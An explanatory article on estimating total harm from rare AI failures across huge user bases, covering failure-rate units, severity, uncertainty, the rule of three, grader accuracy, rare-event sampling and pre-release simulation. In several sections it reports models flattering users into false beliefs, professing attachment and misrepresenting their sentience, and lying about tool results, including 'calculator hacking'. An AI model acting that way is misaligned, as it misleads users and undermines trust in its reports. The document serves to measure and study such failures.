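# Estimating total harm from rare AI failures across very large numbers of users

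## How small failure rates can produce large total harm

An AI system that seldom fails can still do a great deal of harm if enough people use it. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and its users hold 100 million conversations a day, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, or 365,000 a year. Hardly any user would notice, because someone who held ten conversations a day would get a dangerous answer only about once every 27 years on average.

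The same multiplication applies to any software that serves very many people from one design, such as chatbots, the AI-written answers at the top of search results, and recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products a person sees. The inputs are hard to get, partly because companies hold them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) that social media companies record trillions of user actions a week, but outsiders cannot see them and so cannot settle how the feeds affect people. He compared this with medicine before drug regulation, when badly made and fake medicines killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people. Governments took about a century to build a system of checks, and Russell saw nothing close to it for algorithms.

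### Failure, harm, reach, severity and capability

A failure is an output that falls short of a stated standard, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Harm is what happens to a person afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives the example of a user with generic symptoms who worries about having a rare disease. Its researchers find no fault if Claude answers that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, but they grade the conversation "severe" if Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats. That grade is the same whether the user sees a doctor the next day anyway and loses one night's sleep, or starts treating a disease they do not have.

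Researchers examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes away with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values. An AI model rated conversations from "none" to "severe" on each count, and the researchers checked this method against human labels. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

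The researchers saw only snapshots of people's use, so they could identify the potential for disempowerment but could not confirm that anyone came to harm. They did look for signs that users had acted on what Claude wrote, such as messages of regret after sending a text that Claude had drafted. They found disempowerment potential in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and signs of action in only about 0.6%. The gap is at best a rough guide to how often potential leads to harm, because some people who sent a drafted message would have sent something just as bad without help, and others act after they close the window and leave no trace.

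A failure rate is the share of interactions in which a given failure occurs, or the share of users who encounter it in a stated period. An interaction can be a message, a conversation or a recommendation, and the rate depends heavily on which is counted. Suppose the chatbot in the opening example sends ten messages per conversation, and one of them is dangerous when a conversation goes wrong. The failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 per conversation but 1 in a million per message. For people who hold ten conversations a day, it is about 1 in 28 per user per year, assuming everyone faces the same risk. All three figures describe the same fault, and a company could truthfully publish any of them.

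Reach is how many people use a system, and how often, in a stated period. Exposure is narrower than reach because it includes only contact between a person and a system while the system has a given fault. If a developer releases a faulty update on Monday and withdraws it on Thursday, a regular user who didn't use the system that week counts towards the year's reach but had no exposure.

Severity is how bad the result is for the person harmed. It depends on the person as well as the output. A flattering answer about a business plan may lead to an awkward meeting for one user and the loss of their savings for another. Anthropic found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, and disempowerment potential tended to be more severe when the user seemed more vulnerable. The people who encounter a failure may therefore be unusually likely to suffer from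 it, in which case an estimate that assumes an average user will be too low.

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and it has no fixed connection with reach. A highly capable model that only its developers use has almost no reach. Billions of people look at what social media algorithms select, yet Russell said in a talk reported in Computing's *Social media* that these algorithms "are not very intelligent" and have no notion that humans exist or have minds.

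### The case that early systems can do only limited damage

The way reach and capability combine matters to a dispute over how companies should release AI. Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to the public and correcting the faults that turn up in use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a prominent defender of the practice, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how the company came to it. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, developers could learn little from weaker systems except the habit of caution, and OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers making the next one safe by learning from the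 present one.

The argument for releasing weak systems to the public is roughly that their mistakes can do only limited damage, and public use reveals faults that testers miss. The developer corrects these faults and applies the lessons to the next, stronger system, where the same mistakes would have done more harm. A developer that tested its systems only in the laboratory would encounter its first real-world failures later, with a more powerful system and a public that had had no time to adjust.

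Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly argued for releasing AI gradually several times. In a Stanford talk recorded in STVP's *Is developing AI worth the money* (2024), he said that OpenAI ships imperfect products but has a very tight feedback loop, and that people want a gradual rollout because "AI and surprise don't go well together". A year later he told the TED conference that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power*.

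Some early failures fit this account well. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall "Sydney", the early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Google's Gemini image generator failed on historical figures, apparently because nobody had tested it on them. Both faults emerged in public use, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that these were "not highly consequential applications".

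Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the stakes might stay low for some time because organisations are slow to give AI the jobs in which errors are dangerous. They describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but was no help in practice. Such errors are hard to catch in complex models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a major reason safety-critical fields adopt these models decades late.

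When defenders of iterative deployment say the stakes are low, they mean for early systems. Altman told TED that the stakes rise as systems improve, and that a mistake by an agent (an AI system that acts on a person's computer or accounts) is much more serious than a mistake in a chat. At Stanford he acknowledged that future developments could make iterative deployment a worse strategy.

### The case that reach can outweigh capability

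In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in March 2023, Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued that an AI system does not have to be superintelligent to create serious problems. Most writing about AI risk concerned machines far cleverer than people, but Marcus was more worried in the near term about what he called "Mediocre AI", software that is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that language models had posed little problem as laboratory curiosities but could do more damage once criminals took an interest and developers began connecting them to the outside world.

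A mediocre AI system with a billion users can do more total harm than a brilliant one with far fewer. Suppose the brilliant system has 10,000 users and harms 1 in 100 of them in a year, or 100 people. If the mediocre system harms only 1 in 100,000 of its billion users in the same year, it harms 10,000 people, even though each user's risk is a thousand times lower. These figures are invented, but OpenAI had passed a billion users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

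The calculation assumes that each harmed person suffers about equally in the two cases. Someone who thinks capability matters more than the number of users will reject that assumption, because a very capable system might do something far worse than give bad advice, and a single failure might harm everybody. Russell's remarks can support either view. He thinks simple algorithms already have a massive effect because they reach so many people, and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively.

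Marcus meant wide deployment to cover both how many people use the software and how much access it has to the world, and he wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power". His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who has enormous access but no reach in the sense used here. Narayanan and Kapoor also put power ahead of intelligence, though they are much less alarmed. They concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that one misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophically widespread data loss, but they blame the concentration of power in that case more than the accident itself.

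The two positions are less directly opposed than they look. A system can be too weak to do much damage in any one conversation and still do a lot over a year of conversations, so the disagreement depends partly on whether "limited damage" refers to a single incident or to the total. The total also depends on how quickly developers find a fault, because with a billion users, a month's delay can add a lot of harm.

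### Rare serious failures and common slight faults

Total harm can be large when a system works properly for nearly everyone but fails badly for a few users. It can also be large when almost every interaction is slightly flawed, even if no single one matters much.

In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman called chatbot-related psychosis "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", and spoke of a few basis points of people who are close to losing their grip on reality. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so one basis point of a billion users is 100,000 people. He expected OpenAI to be able to deal with those cases. He was more worried about the whole world talking to one model that subtly convinces people of something without anyone intending it.

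Cowen was doubtful, saying that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Russell is closer to Altman. He argues that hundreds of small nudges a day, over many days, can greatly change a person's beliefs and preferences, though he relied on mathematical models of recommender systems because he had no access to the companies' data. The size of the second kind of harm depends on whether slight pushes accumulate in this way or have no lasting effect, which is an empirical question.

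Rare, severe failures and frequent, minor ones can waste the same total amount of time. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations and 1,000 failures a day, if each failure causes somebody 100 hours of trouble, users lose 100,000 hours a day. A fault that wastes 3.6 seconds in every conversation adds up to the same loss. Few people would call the two situations equally bad, but someone who looked only for serious incidents would miss the second one.

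Rare failures and slight, common faults also call for different evidence. A tester could read tens of thousands of conversations without finding a rare failure, but the person it hurts can often say what happened. Examples of a slight fault are easy to find, but no individual can point to a loss, so researchers have to find its effect by comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not.

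User ratings are an unreliable guide to harm. Anthropic found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or on a plan that was not really theirs, but users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. The size of these differences is uncertain because users who rate conversations may not be typical. Even so, a developer who waits for complaints will miss some faults.

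Real systems fall between the two patterns, and one tendency can produce both. In Anthropic's study, the most common route to potentially distorted beliefs was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It ranges from going along with a questionable belief to confirming a delusion. Mild potential for disempowerment appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the type. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would give 1.4 to 2 million mild cases daily, compared with about 77,000 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The study covered only consumer use of Claude, so these figures illustrate scale and are not estimates for any other product.

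To turn figures like these into a total, an estimator must first decide what counts as a failure, find out how often it occurs, and count the people who used the system while it had the fault. The estimator must then subtract the harm that would have occurred without the system from the harm that occurred with it, and judge how severe the added harm was for the people who suffered it.

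## Writing the total as a calculation

The calculation multiplies four numbers and subtracts a fifth:

expected added harm = (interactions × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity) − harm that would have happened anyway

The chatbot in the opening example gives 365,000 dangerous answers in 36.5 billion conversations a year. If 1 in 50 of those answers hurts somebody, and nobody is hurt twice, 7,300 people are harmed. If they lose an average of five days each to illness or distress, the total is 36,500 days. But without the chatbot, some of them would have acted on bad advice from a website or a friend. If they would have lost 20,000 days that way, the added harm is 16,500 days a year. This is an expected value, meaning the average over many imagined years with the same inputs, and the harm in any actual year could be much higher or lower.

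### What each factor leaves out

Counting interactions gives every use the same weight, so a question about a recipe counts as much as a six-hour exchange with someone who has not slept. The count also leaves out people who never use the system but are harmed by what a user does with it.

The failure rate depends on what people ask, which laboratory tests seldom reflect. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm. Such requests made up about 1 in 2,000 queries in a collection of real conversations, so the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request in roughly 1 of every 90,000 queries. This estimate assumes that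 real requests are about as hard to handle as the test requests.

The chance that a failure causes harm depends on the safeguards between the output and the person, such as a filter, a second opinion or the user's own doubts. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes measuring this chance separately, with tests that start from a failure and check how often the safeguards contain it.

Severity needs a unit, such as days or dollars, but some harms have no obvious unit. Srivastava leaves those harms out of the multiplication and assesses them separately. Of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

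The product also leaves out harm that involves no failure. A recommender system can work exactly as its designers specified and still keep a teenager awake until three in the morning. Srivastava uses a separate term for such harm and another for misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system for a harmful purpose.

The amount to subtract depends on how harm is defined. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a definition in which a decision harms a person only if that person would have been better off without it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues apply the same idea to cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. AI could change any of the three numbers. The same is true of advice. Someone who would have asked a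 doctor one question may ask a chatbot fifty, so an estimator can't calculate the harm without AI just by applying a doctor's error rate to the same number of questions.

The subtraction can give a negative answer, meaning the system prevented more harm than it caused. Uncertainty in the totals can also hide a real effect. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that cost by 5%, it would add $25 billion, which is too small a change to detect by subtracting two totals this uncertain. It is usually better to estimate the difference directly by comparing similar people with and without the system.

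### When heavy users are also the most vulnerable

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 900,000 light and 100,000 heavy. The heavy users encounter failures more often, are more likely to be harmed by each one, and suffer more when they are harmed. The figures below are invented.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Average over users | Average over the relevant events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user per year | 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
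| Failure rate per conversation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,143 | 1 in 3,220 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| Days lost per harm | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| Total days lost per year | 180 | 50,000 | 1,415 | 50,180 |

The true total is 50,180 days. Averaging each factor over all users and then multiplying the averages gives 1,415 days, about one thirty-fifth of that. The average severity of 2.8 days, for example, comes mostly from light users, who are hardly ever harmed.

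The last column gives the right answer because it averages the failure rate over conversations, the chance of harm over failures, and severity over harms. Srivastava's version of the formula does this by using the chance of harm given a failure, and the severity given both a failure and harm. An estimator rarely has those averages, so it is safer to calculate each group separately and add the results.

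Some evidence suggests that heavy use and vulnerability go together. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it more if they chose. Those who used it most socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence on it. Multiplying averages gives a misleading total whether heavy use caused these differences or people prone to dependence chose to use it more.

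### Converting between messages, conversations and people

The rate per conversation equals the rate per message times the average number of messages in a conversation, divided by the average number of bad messages in conversations that have at least one. The same method converts a rate per conversation into a rate per person.

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is bad, conversations average 20 messages, and each bad conversation contains four bad messages. Then 1 in 2,000 conversations is bad. If each user has 300 conversations a year, and those who have any bad conversations have five, then 3% of users have a bad conversation in a year. For a million users, the yearly total is 600,000 bad messages in 150,000 conversations, affecting 30,000 people.

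The divisors are usually hard to find, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two rates for possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These are signs in what users wrote, not failures by ChatGPT, but the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI doesn't report how many messages the average user sends. If it were 35 a week, and the signs were spread randomly across messages, about 0.35% of users would show them. The actual share is a fifth of that, which implies about five such messages from each user who showed signs. If the average were only seven messages a week, the two rates would fit without any clustering.

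Time periods also need converting, and multiplying a weekly share of users by 52 is usually wrong. If 0.07% of a fixed group of users show signs each week, the share over a year can range from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

### The chance of at least one failure

If each use fails independently with probability p, a person's chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

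*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues described earlier, found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations. If p is that rate, someone who holds 300 conversations a year has about a 21% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. After three years, or 900 conversations, the chance reaches 50%.

The share of users who have such a conversation each year is 21% only if every user faces the same risk. If 99% of users face no risk and the other 1% face a risk of 1 in 13 per conversation, the overall rate is still 1 in 1,300, but only 1% of users have a severe conversation in a year, and they average 23 each. Repeat failures in the same person don't increase the number of people affected. With the same overall rate and number of conversations, the true share of users could be anything from 0.08%, if the people who encounter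 the failure encounter it every time, to 23%, if nobody encounters it twice. The 21% figure, which assumes independence, is near the top of that range.

The risk of failure also varies between one person's conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For the same average risk, this variation slightly raises that chance, whereas variation between people lowers it. Two conversations with a 10% risk each give a 19% chance of at least one failure, while one with a 20% risk and one with none give 20%.

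Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so their data cannot show how many people had the severe ones. Other data suggest that these conversations are strongly clustered in a small number of people. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers for emotional cues, such as pet names, over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most cues, most users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a small number triggered it in more than half. A failure that arises mainly in emotional conversations would probably cluster in the same people, although the cues themselves are not failures.

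*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All of them had chatbots that professed romantic or strong platonic attachment and misrepresented their own sentience or abilities. Because the researchers selected participants who reported harm, the logs can't be used to estimate how often these failures affect ordinary users. But the same people experienced both failures, so adding up the number of people affected by each would count some people twice.

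### Carrying the uncertainty through

Suppose someone estimates the total at 1,000 days lost but knows the failure rate, the chance of harm and the severity only to within a factor of 3 each. If all three errors run in the same direction, the total could be wrong by as much as a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the true total could be anywhere from about 37 to 27,000 days.

Independent errors partly cancel. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rule that when uncorrelated quantities are multiplied, the squares of their relative uncertainties add. That rule suits small errors, but for errors as large as a factor of 3, the same method works on logarithms and gives a combined factor of 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7. The range is then roughly 150 to 6,700 days, which is still a 45-fold spread. The errors may well not be independent, because someone who takes all three numbers from people who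 reported harm will probably overstate all three.

The middle estimate is also lower than the expected total, because the high possibilities lie much further from it than the low ones. If the range of 150 to 6,700 covers 95% of the probability, and the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve, the expected total is about 1,600 days.

Point estimates can also hide how likely an extreme result is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) gives a toy example in which nine factors of 0.1 are multiplied to get a 1 in a billion chance of intelligent life arising at each star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that makes it practically impossible for there to be no intelligent life. Letting each factor fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2 leaves the average product unchanged but raises the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude. Similarly, a middle estimate of 1,000 days lost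 is compatible with a fair chance that the system does almost no harm.

### When harm is not proportional to the count

The formula assumes that twice as many failures do twice as much harm, but the total can also depend on how the failures are distributed among people. Suppose it takes 30 flattering conversations to persuade someone to give up a medical treatment. A thousand such conversations would persuade nobody if a thousand people had one each, but would persuade all 20 people if 20 had 50 each. Concentration can also reduce the total. Someone who has lost their savings by following a chatbot's advice has none left to lose the next week, so ten such failures do less harm if they all affect one person than if they affect ten people. Estimating the total therefore requires knowing how many failures each person encountered and how harm grows with that number.

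Repeated exposure can also change the failure rate. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but respond worse many messages later. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted beliefs usually grew during a conversation, as users sought agreement, received it and built on it. In such conversations one failure makes the next more likely, so a single value of p cannot describe them.

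### Checking a published total

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. They first used OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that Americans held 12 million conversations seeking support on these subjects. They then applied the failure rates from OpenAI's tests, which work out at about one in three over the year.

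But OpenAI had chosen the test cases for their difficulty and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the total would be 120,000. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of about a factor of two, which is far too small to cover that difference. Their main aim was to compare 2025 with 2024, and that comparison is more reliable than the total because a bias that is the same in both years cancels out.

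Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with a figure like this:

1. What is the unit? The 4 million are conversations that contained a failure. One person may account for many of them, and the estimate does not show how many people came to harm.
2. What is the denominator? Here it is the 12 million conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm. Measured against all chatbot conversations, the rate would look tiny.
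3. What period does it cover? The total is for a calendar year, but it rests on a weekly share of users, so someone in distress for two months may count eight times.
4. What is the comparison? The total subtracts nothing for what these users would have read or heard elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues themselves say that a full analysis must take account of harm avoided.
5. How severe is the harm? The count gives the same weight to a reply that failed to discourage self-harm and one that actively encouraged it.

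## Measuring a failure rate too low to appear in ordinary tests

The weakest input in the estimate of 4 million failed conversations about suicide and self-harm was the failure rate, which came from test cases that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. Testing on ordinary conversations avoids that bias, but a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not occur at all in a test of a few thousand.

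### What a clean test can rule out

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule holds because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At this confidence level, a test of 3,000 conversations with no failures rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures.

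*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3%. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 3,000 of the 3 million clean conversations were with teenagers, the test would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000 for them.

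The true rate may be far below the upper limit, or zero. At 100 million conversations a day, a test of 3,000 conversations with no failures is consistent with anywhere from zero to 100,000 failures a day. Measuring a rate also takes many more trials than ruling one out. The margin of error on a count of rare events is roughly twice the count's square root, so measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 100 failures. For a 1-in-a-million failure, that takes about 100 million trials.

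The rule assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of each other. Ten thousand rewordings of one question reveal little about other questions. One safe answer also doesn't show that a question is safe, because a chatbot's wording is partly random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always used its most likely wording, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request.

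### Why most flags for a rare failure are wrong

People can't read millions of conversations, so developers have AI models grade them. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 contains a failure, which is about how often OpenAI detected possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 99.9% of sound messages (its specificity). In a million messages, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 sound messages, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

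Treating every flag as a failure would overstate the rate elevenfold. Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms corrects this only if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right. If the true specificity is 99.91%, the grader raises about 990 flags, and the subtraction gives a negative number of failures.

When failures are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. *The First Positive*, a paper on interpreting medical tests, considers a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. A false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 cuts the share of positive results that are correct from 100% to 4.9%. Lowering the sensitivity from 100% to 90% then reduces that share only to 4.5%. Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to establish. By the rule of three, a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 healthy people could still have a rate as high as 3 in 13,000, at which fewer than 2%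 of positives would be correct.

A grader's score on a test set can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in use. If half the messages in a test set were failures, 99.9% of the flags from the grader in the example would be correct. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for problems that nobody had thought to test for, and compared the judges on a test set in which bad cases were more common than in real use. This is a sensible way to find the best judge, but it doesn't show what share of that judge's flags would be correct in ordinary traffic.

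Sheahan also narrowed the search to conversations where the user's mood had worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Doubling the failure rate in the example would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 15%.

People can check a thousand flags by hand and discard the false alarms. Counting the failures the grader missed is harder. In the example, the grader misses 10 failures among almost a million unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of those messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

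### Sampling where failures are more likely

Researchers can reduce the work by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 1 conversation in a million contains a failure, and a simple filter picks out the riskiest 1% of conversations, which contain 90% of the failures. Within that 1%, the failure rate is about 1 in 11,000, so a sample of 100,000 should contain about nine failures. Multiplying the rate in that sample by 1% gives the group's contribution to the overall rate. The remaining failures occur in about 1 in 10 million of the other conversations. A sample of any ordinary size will miss them, so researchers can't easily tell whether they make up a tenth of the total or half.

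Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's answers. Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more likely and sampled from the altered version. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

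Researchers are still improving these techniques. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but keep shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem most likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Angell's and Liu's methods both need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots. Both methods estimate how often a given request produces a bad answer, so estimating total harm also requires knowing how often people make such requests.

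### Forecasting from near misses

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. It uses how close each test query came to producing one, and has four steps:

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has only ever produced safe answers may still have a 1 in a million chance of producing a dangerous one.
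2. Rank the queries by that probability to find the extreme quantiles. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value is roughly the level that 1 query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that 1 in 100 reaches.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If the scores have what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, these points lie close to a straight line, so fit one.
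4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line means each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 10^−6, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, for the 1-in-10,000 query and about 1 in 2,400 for the 1-in-100,000 query.

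Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

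Total harm depends more on the combined risk from all queries than on the most dangerous query, and the combined risk can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once. With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

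The tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which have since been superseded. The test queries and the "deployment" queries also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as models improve. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on eleven newer models, using real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

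Such underestimates can occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to results from ordinary prompts can't predict the failures these rare prompts cause.

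Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the test set represents actual use, random error tends to push the forecast up, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. A record of mild overestimates therefore doesn't guarantee a safety margin, because the forecast can still be far too low when a new kind of input appears. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but they have not tried it on any model the size of a leading chatbot.

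### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer with a popular chatbot can test a new model on past conversations instead of guessing what users will ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method. The company samples recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a message from the user and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of failure, and an AI grader counts the known kinds. The researchers record the resulting rates as a fixed forecast, then run the same grader on real conversations after release and compare the rates.

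In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from lying about the results of a web search to helping with violent crime. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast before the model's release in March 2026. In April, after improving the simulation, they replaced it with a new forecast, but no one on the team had yet looked at the outcomes.

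The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7. The GPT-5.4 forecasts ranged from almost exact to badly wrong, as these examples show (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Failure | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
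| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, so any estimate of total cases based on it would have been too low by the same factor. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

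A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which failures will become more common. For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, there were only 13 cases where a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models have failed on, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, for which those tests had recorded no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change. Across all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time when the rate changed by that much.

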